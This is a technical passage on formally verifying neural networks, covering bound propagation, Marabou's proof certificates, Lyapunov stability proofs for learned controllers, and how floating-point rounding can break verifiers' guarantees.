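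A program can check one output by substituting the output's values into the specification. A proof about the whole function has to cover infinitely many inputs, so a network verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the specified region whose output violates the specification. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving safety requires a certificate that no counterexample exists.

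The networks in the next few examples consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, s). It is active when s is positive and it outputs s, and inactive when s is negative and it outputs 0. Once the verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active, the network is linear, and a linear program can decide whether the specification holds. But each extra ReLU doubles the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The problem is NP-complete even for simple specifications, so no known method is fast on every network.

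### Bounding a network with two ReLUs

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side equals |x|, so the claim is true, but interval arithmetic cannot confirm it directly. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum is [0, 2], which is too wide for the same reason as with x − x.

Branch and bound gets around this by splitting the region, here at 0.

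| | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the sum | 1 | 1 |

Every x lies in one of the halves, so the claim holds on the whole region.

Bound propagation with straight lines does better than intervals. If the input s of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. In the sum the two x terms cancel, which leaves exactly 1, and no split is necessary.

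*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the output of a large network. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. Its worst value is easy to find on a box, where each input has its own lower and upper limit. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network.

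Sometimes the lines are also too loose. If we subtract ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(−2x − 1) from the sum above, the result never exceeds 1/2, but the best upper bound these lines give on the whole region is 1. After a split at 0, the expression on the right half is just x − ReLU(2x − 1). With α = 1/2, the lower line for this ReLU is x − 1/2, so the difference is at most 1/2. The same argument gives a bound of 1/2 on the left half.

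In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of bound propagation, and if that is inconclusive, it splits the input region into smaller boxes. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which means the property is unproven and the network should not be used on its own.

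### A contradiction for the right half

To certify the right half of the first example, call the two ReLU outputs p and q. Between 0 and 1, p equals x and q equals 0. A counterexample would have to satisfy all four of these inequalities:

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | limit of the right half | 1 |
| p − x ≤ 0 | the first ReLU is active | 1 |
| q ≤ 0 | the second ReLU is inactive | 1 |
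| −p − q < −1 | the sum exceeds 1 | 1 |

Adding them gives 0 < 0, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees refutations of this kind, except that here the last inequality is strict, so a total of 0 is enough. The left half has a matching refutation, and together with the split at 0, the two refutations prove the claim.

### Marabou's proof trees

Marabou is a network verifier that splits on ReLUs. It first ignores the ReLU conditions and solves the remaining linear constraints. If they have no solution, no counterexample exists. If the solution also satisfies the ReLU conditions, it is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and repeats the process on each.

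This search forms a tree. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to write out the tree as a proof. They knew of no earlier network verifier that could certify its "no" answers. Each branching in the proof corresponds to a ReLU, and each leaf contains the multipliers for a contradiction.

Their example is a tiny network with inputs x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. It computes b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁ and finally y = ReLU(b₂). The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three leaves:

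| Case | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| First active, second inactive | y = 0, but y must be at least 0.25 |
| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0, but −2(x₁ − x₂) is at most −2 |

In the last case, the certificate consists of the multipliers −2, 1 and −2 for the equations x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 and b₁ − f₁ = 0. The weighted sum is

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

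Given the limits on x₁, x₂ and b₂, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can never be 0.

This format tolerates rounding well because the multipliers apply to equations. Any multipliers produce an equation that follows from the original ones, and the checker only has to confirm that no values within the limits satisfy it. If rounding had changed the last −2 to −1.999, the sum would contain an extra 0.001(b₁ − f₁). Since b₁ is at most 4 and f₁ at least 0, the left-hand side would still be at most −1.996. Neumaier and Shcherbina's lower bound also uses the variables' limits to account for rounding error.

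Marabou tightens the limits on its variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of every step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues store only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its upper limit. With each list, the limit can be derived directly from the limits of the current subproblem. Some deductions come from the ReLU itself and have no such list. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records these deductions as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a few fixed rules.

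### Testing the proofs on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, by checking four properties of each network. Marabou determined that 113 of the 180 queries had no counterexample and produced a proof for each of the 113.

The proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. Isac and colleagues passed the subproblems at those leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses sound arithmetic. It confirmed in less than 20 seconds each that none had a solution. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even though some of its certificates were wrong.

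About one leaf in 19,000 failed, but 16 of the 113 proofs contained at least one failed leaf. A proof with a failed leaf does not establish the result for the whole region until someone repairs that leaf. The repair takes little computation because a leaf is a much simpler problem than the original query. General-purpose solvers are far too slow to be practical on whole networks.

Writing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it. The running-time comparison slightly favors proof production, because Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which could not yet produce proofs. They left preprocessing on. It simplifies the query before the proof begins, so an error there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong query.

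### Redoing the arithmetic in Imandra

The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new one written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra computes without rounding and can prove theorems about the code it runs.

Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a leaf, the leaf's linear constraints have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that all eight of Marabou's ReLU rules are sound. They deferred the theorem that combines these results, which states that an accepted tree rules out every counterexample, so the program is not yet a fully verified checker.

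Desmartin and colleagues compared the C++ and Imandra checkers on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small wheeled robot. Both accepted every proof. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They attribute much of the gap to data structures chosen to make proving easy, and expect faster ones to help.

These checks are too slow to run while the robot is operating, but they only need to run once, before it goes into use, and all 90 take less than three hours. Proofs with a million leaves could take too long even for a one-time check.

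### Certificates in fractions

In December 2025, Gokavarapu proposed that verifiers export all their evidence as fractions. This evidence includes Farkas certificates and multipliers that certify bounds, like the dual values for the two generators.

If x is between 0 and 1 and a ReLU has input s = −2x − 1/5, adding 2 × (−x ≤ 0) to s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5. The ReLU is therefore inactive on the whole region, and the verifier never has to split on it. The weighted sum must match the coefficients of the new bound exactly, so rounded values from a floating-point solver would need to be repaired first. Marabou's format avoids this repair.

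A companion proposal, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, designs a whole verifier around such certificates. The verifier can merge results from different branches. If an output y is at most 0 on one half of a region and at most 1 on the other, then y ≤ 1 on the whole region, and the verifier can reuse that bound elsewhere. In the worked example, y never exceeds 1. The merged bound proves this, but the Farkas certificate refutes only y ≥ 1.1 because its format has no strict inequalities.

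Both proposals consist of proofs, pseudocode and examples worked by hand, and neither reports a working implementation. The second also includes a plan for experiments, but no results. Of the exact certificates for networks described here, only Marabou's have been run through an implemented checker. The size of the others for a network like those in ACAS Xu is unknown.

### Networks that prove stability

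The specifications so far concern a single output, but a controller must also behave well over time, for example by returning a drone to level flight after a gust of wind. Checking one command cannot establish that. Control engineers prove it with a Lyapunov function V, which gives every state of the system a number, rather like an energy, that falls at each step. Finding such a function by hand can be hard, so researchers now train networks to serve as V.

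Write g(x) for the state that follows x under the controller. The proof needs a box around the target state, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, such that:

1. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else.
2. For every x in the box with V(x) < ρ, the next state g(x) is also in the box, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

A system that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there, because V only falls. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the system approaches the target.

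Suppose a platform's tilt of x degrees grows by 20% at each step unless a motor corrects it, and the motor can correct at most 0.3 degrees per step. The controller applies a correction of x, up to this limit. Take V(x) = |x|, which is the two-ReLU network above, with κ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and a box from −2 to 2. A tilt of up to 0.3 degrees shrinks to a fifth of its size. A larger tilt becomes 1.2x − 0.3, which is at most 0.9x when x ≤ 1. Every tilt below 1 degree therefore shrinks by at least 10% per step.

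At 1.6 degrees the motor is too weak to reduce the tilt, which grows to 1.62 degrees at the next step, and the platform eventually tips over. If the verifier had to show that V falls everywhere in the box, it would reject a good certificate. Li and colleagues therefore use α,β-CROWN to prove that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ or the requirements of the second condition hold.

They also allow for disturbances. If wind adds at most 0.05 degrees at each step, the next tilt is at most 0.9|x| + 0.05, which stays below 1. In general, the largest disturbance divided by κ must not exceed ρ, and here 0.05/0.1 is only 0.5.

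Both sides of V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) are 0 at the target, so even slightly loose bounds cannot confirm the inequality nearby. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. If they leave out the neighbourhood, the proof shows that the system reaches it and stays there, which is usually all an engineer wants.

A barrier function h proves that a system never leaves a safe set, without showing that it gets anywhere in particular. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0. For a system that moves continuously, the condition is that in every safe state

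rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Let h be a cart's distance from a wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. At 4 metres the cart may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second, at 1 metre only at 0.5, and at the wall not at all.

### Learner, checker and counterexample

A trained V may violate the conditions somewhere. In the usual loop, a learner fits V, and often the controller too, to a set of example states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the examples and fits again. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate.

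For the platform, suppose the learner keeps V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1 but proposes ρ = 1.4. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 1.2, where the next tilt is 1.14 but the condition allows at most 1.08. The learner lowers ρ to 1.1, and the verifier finds another counterexample, x = 1.05. With ρ = 1, no counterexamples remain.

Li and colleagues point out that this loop tends to need a carefully chosen starting network, and that the network it produces may be hard to verify even when it is correct. They prefer certified training. Because α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, the training program can adjust the network's weights to improve the bounds. The program divides the region into boxes, penalises every box where the condition remains unproved, and splits the boxes where it is hardest to prove. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, a network trained this way was five times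 faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

### Invariants and ranking functions for circuits

The system being verified need not contain a learned component. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train neural networks to prove properties of digital circuits, but the networks do not become part of the chip.

Circuit designers distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). An inductive invariant proves safety. It is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad state, and has no step leading out of it. A ranking function proves liveness by assigning each state a number that decreases until the good event happens.

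Giacobbe and colleagues combine the two in one network, which gives each state a whole number as its rank. A small monitor runs alongside the circuit and flags certain states, chosen so that any violation of the specification would pass through flagged states infinitely often. For some threshold k, the network must satisfy two conditions:

1. Every starting state has a rank of at most k.
2. From any state with a rank of at most k, the next state's rank is no higher, and it is at least 1 lower if the current state is flagged.

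The states with ranks up to k form the invariant. A circuit has finitely many states, so the rank can fall only a finite number of times, and a violation is impossible.

In their example, a counter runs from 0 to 63 and then starts again. Signal a is on while the count is below 60, and signal b is on when it reaches 60. The specification requires a to stay on until b comes on. While the circuit waits for b, the rank is 61 minus the count. This rank falls at every tick, so the wait must end.

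The loop starts with no examples. An integer-programming solver chooses weights that satisfy both conditions on the examples collected so far, and a separate solver searches all the circuit's states and steps for a violation. If no weights fit the examples, the program enlarges the network, up to a set limit. Failure at that limit means only that the method found no proof.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on 634 verification tasks. For specifications that combined safety and liveness, it beat the leading conventional tools on 61% of the tasks and was at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. For safety alone it had no advantage, since every tool finished 80% of those tasks within a second. A bad proposal leads only to another round of training.

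### What a proof in advance saves

Proving a network correct in advance removes the need to check its outputs while the system runs. The controller can react as fast as the network computes, and the designers don't have to find a fallback that is safe in every situation and always ready in time. This matters a great deal for collision avoidance, because doing nothing, the obvious fallback, may cause the crash. A burst of unusual inputs, such as a power company might see in a heatwave, also can't overwhelm the fallback, provided those inputs lie in the proved region.

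The proof covers only the stated region, so something still has to check that the input is in it, as with the network that gives the day of the week. For the platform, a single check at the start is enough. If the tilt starts below 1 degree, the proof guarantees that it stays below 1 degree. The guarantee depends on the equation describing the platform correctly. If the motor wears out and can correct only 0.15 degrees, a tilt of 0.9 degrees grows to 0.93, and the proof no longer applies to the machine, although it is still valid for the equation. The proofs about controllers also treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the program in the machine rounds its results.

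Scale is the hardest limit to overcome. Cutting every side of a box into ten parts produces 100 smaller boxes if the system has two state variables, a million if it has six and a trillion if it has twelve. Verifiers avoid most of this by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but the number of boxes still tends to grow with the number of variables. The control examples that Li and colleagues gave in 2026 are correspondingly small. They verify the stability of an oscillator with two state variables, and their largest named test is the drone. Circuits with far more states can be checked because solvers handle many states at once, but the speedups on 634 tasks do not carry over to a vehicle with a camera.

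Retraining is a practical problem even for small networks. A proof tree contains multipliers for one set of weights, so the team has to run the verifier again after every update. The team can try the old Lyapunov function first, which may still work if the controller has changed only a little. But the verifier may find a counterexample or run out of time, and then the new version cannot act alone, however well it does in tests. If a network kept learning while in use, each update would have to wait until a new proof was ready.

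## Proofs about real numbers and networks that run in floating point

Some neural networks use the function SoftSign, which computes x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails in float32 for the inputs 15 and 15.00000286. The input 15 gives 15/16 = 0.9375. For 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but float32 numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the machine rounds it up to 16.00000381. The result is 0.93749994, which is smaller than the result for 15.

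A proof that SoftSign always increases is correct, but the program computes a slightly different function. Szász and colleagues therefore call a network verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as a function of real numbers, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of the outputs that the deployed program can produce. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so their proofs do not cover rounding in the deployed program.

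When Imandra rechecks Marabou's proofs in exact fractions, rounding in the checker cannot hide a mistake in a proof, but the robot's network still rounds. The proof would apply directly to that network only if the network also ran in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.

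The gap affects counterexamples too. Manino and colleagues translated a set of networks into C, together with 208 properties that real-number verifiers had refuted. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples produced a violation in the C program.

### Counterexamples to verified robustness

Jia and Rinard were the first to search systematically for inputs for which rounding errors break a verifier's guarantees. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small photographs, and used the verifier MIPVerify to prove that small changes to an image could not change the class the network assigned to it. Each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

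In "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error", Jia and Rinard dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched within the permitted changes for an image that the running network classified differently. They tested 32 images from each of two data sets with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, the layers that apply a small filter across the whole image. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a counterexample, including 32 that used the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors.

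These images were at the very limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 out of 320 doesn't estimate how often an ordinary proof fails. But a proof of robustness is supposed to hold even at that limit.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying changes of up to 0.1 and promising robustness only up to 0.09999. Their reason is that nobody has proved that the difference covers the rounding errors, which are much larger in some networks than in others.

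Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses bound propagation. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were so loose that it never certified an image near the edge of robustness, and they could get a false proof from it only by choosing the network's weights themselves.

### Sums in an unknown order

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for rounding in their own calculations. The resulting interval contains the exact output, but it may not contain the output of the deployed program.

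Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 4, 4, 2, 1000 and −1000. From left to right, the running totals are 4, 8, 10, 1010 and 10. Every step is exact, so interval arithmetic returns [10, 10]. If the machine starts with 1000 instead and then adds 4, the sum 1004 rounds to 1000. The other 4 and the 2 are lost in the same way, and adding −1000 gives 0. The interval contains the exact sum but not the 0 that the machine can produce by adding in a different order.

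Szász and colleagues prove several general facts about such sums:

- Interval arithmetic always encloses the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses.
- If the program always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it with the same number format, the interval also encloses the program's result.
- If the program may use any order, there are sums for which the verifier's interval misses a possible result.
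- Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, with or without their signs, does not always lead to the smallest possible result, so a verifier cannot use this shortcut to find a safe lower bound.

They suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard in general.

To test existing tools, researchers altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the number format or the order of additions. One altered network classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when a graphics processor handled them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

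Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on four altered networks. All ten configurations detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest network, and four detected it in a harder one. None detected it in the hardest network or in the one that reacted to the number format, so no configuration covered every deployment. The researchers attributed the four successes on the harder network to luck, since they had proved that the underlying methods do not guarantee detection.

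None of the eight computing environments in the experiment triggered the hardest network, so the danger from that one remains theoretical. All of these networks were constructed deliberately, so they matter most to a company that buys a network from someone else and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. A company that trains its own network has more reason to ask how large the rounding errors of ordinary networks are.

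### A robustness test that allows for rounding

Murray studied this question for a simple and fast kind of certificate. A classifier scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. Its answer for an input x is robust if the choice stays the same for every input within a distance ε of x, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the input's values.

The margin m(x) is the difference between the highest score and a competing one. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. The answer is therefore robust if, for every competing class,

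m(x) > Lε.

Suppose a photograph scores 3.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", with L = 1.6 and ε = 0.3. The margin is 0.5 and can fall by at most Lε = 0.48, so "cat" stays ahead of "dog".

This test does not work directly for a floating-point network, because it is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding can make the network's output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. If the output jumps by 0.00001 between inputs that are 10⁻⁸ apart, L would have to be at least 1,000. Float32 inputs near zero can be as close as about 10⁻⁴⁵, and no useful value of L could allow for a jump between inputs that close.

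Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin. Let E₁ bound this deviation at x, and let E₂ bound it at every input within ε of x. Suppose that for the photograph E₁ is 0.004 and E₂ is 0.005, and the program computes a margin of 0.5.

1. The real-number margin at x is at least 0.5 − 0.004 = 0.496.
2. Within a distance of 0.3, the real-number margin is at least 0.496 − 0.48 = 0.016.
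3. The margin that the program computes at any of these inputs is at least 0.016 − 0.005 = 0.011.

The computed margin stays positive, so the program cannot switch to "dog". With m̂(x) as the computed margin, the general test is

m̂(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

If the two bounds were 0.012 and 0.013, the left-hand side would be −0.005. The certifier would then issue no certificate, even though the real-number test passes.

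The certifier finds the bounds one layer at a time. The deviation after a layer is at most the deviation before it multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch its input, plus the layer's rounding error. The input has no deviation, because the network uses it exactly. If the first layer adds an error of 1 millionth, and the second stretches by a factor of 2 and adds 3 millionths, the deviation after the second layer is at most 5 millionths. The certifier must also show that no number becomes too large for the format, because the rounding rule would then not apply.

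These bounds hold for every order of addition. For the three-digit machine, the usual bound on a rounded sum puts any result within about 41 of the exact sum, 10. That range is much wider than the interval [10, 10], but it contains both 10 and 0. A verifier can therefore be practically sound without knowing the order, provided that the hardware rounds each operation as the floating-point standard requires.

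### Ordinary and altered networks

Before building this certifier, Murray looked for false certificates from an existing one, which Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and which computes in exact fractions. For each of three float32 networks, Murray found certified images that had a counterexample, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The existing certifier overestimates how much a network's output can change, but in these cases the overestimate was too small to absorb the rounding.

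Nobody needs a certificate for such small changes, so Murray repeated the search at the values of ε that Tobler and colleagues had used. This time each certified image came from the standard test set, and each counterexample had to be an image with ordinary 8-bit pixels. Murray found no counterexamples for the networks as trained. Their rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the test by a wide margin.

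Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger. Accuracy on the digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Lipschitz constants stayed exactly the same.

| Images | ε | Refuted, trained network | Refuted, altered network | Share of the altered network's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| Photographs | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

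The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. A certifier that models real arithmetic cannot distinguish the trained networks from the altered ones, because it does not account for rounding errors. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted and certified nothing on the altered networks at these values of ε.

### The cost in certified accuracy

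Allowing for rounding makes the test harder to pass. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the tool certified as robust. ERAN is an existing verifier that allows for rounding in the network as well.

| Data | Murray, real numbers | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, real numbers | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
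| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| Particle collisions | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – |

The measurements come from running the same network in double precision before deployment. The difference between the two results, plus the small proven error of the double-precision run, usually gives a much tighter error bound than the worst-case bound.

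The photographs lose the most because they are large relative to their ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the margin that the real-number test requires grows with ε. Measured as a distance from zero, a typical photograph is 207 times as large as its ε, and a typical character is 35 times as large. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point.

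The comparison with Murray's certifier favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN's own float32 version certified almost nothing on four of the five image data sets, so Murray modified it to allow for less rounding than a sound analysis would. ERAN also had to rule out a smaller set of changes to each image. It still lost most of its certificates on three data sets, because it adds a rounding allowance to every multiplication and these allowances build up through the network. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

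Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, but neither could certify anything in float16, a 16-bit format. Many accelerators multiply in float16 and add in float32, and Murray leaves a certifier for this mixed arithmetic to future work.

The mathematical theory is proved in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray developed both with generative AI. Rocq checks every step of a proof regardless of who wrote it, so Murray only had to audit the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The Python program had no such check, so Murray compared its real-number part with the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues on three networks, where the results matched exactly, and audited the rest by hand.

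The certificates also apply only to programs that round as the theory assumes. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, replaces very small float32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in a slower program that performs one operation at a time. The theory does not yet cover activation functions that round, such as SoftSign, or hardware that merges several operations into one.

The same approach could extend a stability proof to a running controller. The proof for the tilting platform allows a total disturbance of up to 0.1 degrees per step, and wind accounts for 0.05 degrees of this. If someone proves that rounding changes the motor's correction by less than 0.05 degrees, the stability proof also covers the floating-point controller.

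### Networks in fixed-point arithmetic

Another remedy is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 1/16. Addition is then integer addition, which is exact and gives the same result in any order. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error is at most one unit.

This holds only if every result fits in the format. With a unit of 1/16, an 8-bit number can range from −8 to 7.9375, so on a machine that wraps around on overflow, 5 + 4 gives −7. As *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) points out, a smaller unit reduces the rounding error but also shrinks the range. The designer therefore also has to prove that overflow cannot occur.

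One way to get a guarantee is to verify the fixed-point network itself. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains why this is easier than verifying a floating-point network. Each binary digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the matching digits of the two numbers and a carry from the digit before, whereas floating-point addition must first shift the numbers to align their digits. But most verifiers represent networks with real numbers, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that integers need fundamentally different representations, such as integer programs.

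The alternative is to bound the difference between the fixed-point network and the original, then prove that the original satisfies the specification by at least that margin. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives such a bound for each neuron by adding up the errors from converting the weights, multiplying and cutting off digits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tests a more precise method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For the two smallest input regions tested, its bounds were on average 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower.

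Fixed point seems the most practical of these options for a small controller on a cheap chip, because such chips often compute in integers already. A network that needs a wide range of values may lose accuracy when converted. The fixed-point version also needs new tests, because rounding the weights can change its outputs.

### Fixing the order of operations

If the program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order, which makes interval arithmetic sound in practice. A single-threaded C program on a simple processor can meet this condition, but meeting it on a graphics processor is much harder.

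ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues list several other ways in which the running program can differ from the file:

- The software may choose between different convolution methods while it runs.
- It may merge neighbouring layers to save time.
- Mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential differently.
- Parallel processors may finish parts of a sum in a different order each time.

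According to *TAO*, forcing a graphics processor to perform operations in one fixed order means giving up the manufacturer's optimised libraries and redesigning the parallel sums by hand. Any later change to the software could also invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

*TorchLean* (2026), a framework for describing networks in the proof assistant Lean, makes this statement part of the network's definition. The user can run a network with a bit-by-bit model of float32, or prove theorems about it with a simpler model of rounding that leaves out infinite values. The user can also run the network on ordinary floating-point hardware, which is fast, but the framework then lists that hardware as an assumption.

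### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse the code that will run, including its rounding. In principle, this closes the gap between the proof and the running network, provided the compiler and processor work correctly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance which programs were safe, and they gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program.

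On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no answer for the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and none wrong. Most wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but do not lead anyone to trust an unsafe program. Only PeSCo made the more dangerous error of declaring unsafe programs safe, which it did for ten programs.

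| Type of program | Correct answers, average of the eight tools |
|---|---|
| Single layers | 42% |
| Single activation functions | 25% |
| Small networks made for the benchmark | 6–10% |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 3% |
| Networks that predict how a system moves | 0% |

The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the programs and gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a bug in ESBMC that had caused hundreds of wrong answers. For now, these tools can check an activation function or a single small layer, but not a typical controller.

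### Checking the output instead

The remedies so far are attempts to prove something about every output a network could produce. A checker that reads the actual output can avoid the problem. The network for the two infusion pumps sends two floating-point numbers, and each is exactly a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The checker can convert them without error, add them and compare the sum with 4/5. It therefore tests the network's proposal after any change caused by rounding.

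This works under three conditions:

1. The specification concerns only this input and this output.
2. The output that takes effect is exactly the one that the checker accepted.

Robustness fails the first condition because it also concerns the network's answers to nearby inputs. Murray's certifier examines one input at a time and takes only milliseconds, but it cannot rely on the output alone. One computed answer gives no information about how rounding would affect the neighbouring ones, so the certifier needs its bounds on the deviation.

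The second condition is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the checker accepts rates of 0.1 and 0.697 millilitres an hour, which add up to 0.797. If the pumps then round each rate to two decimal places, they deliver 0.10 and 0.70, and the total reaches the forbidden 0.8. The program has to round first and check afterwards. Similarly, if the checker accepts the output of one run of the network but the pumps use the output of a second run on another chip, the second output may differ slightly and has not been checked.

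*TAO*, a protocol for customers who rent computing power, checks whether the provider ran the agreed network. If a customer's own run gives a noticeably different result, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation and tests whether rounding could explain the difference. *TAO* would accept a total rate of 5 millilitres an hour from a badly trained pump network if the provider had run that network faithfully, but the pump checker would reject it.

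A vehicle controller outputs a command, such as a steering angle. A checker can read the command exactly, but whether the command is safe depends on where the vehicle goes next. The specification therefore has to include a model of the vehicle's motion. The checker also has to finish before the next command is due.

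## Learned controllers under a run-time guard

A steering command has no fixed limit like the one on the pumps' total rate, so a guard needs a different test. The Simplex architecture lets a command through if a simpler controller could still return the system to safety afterwards.

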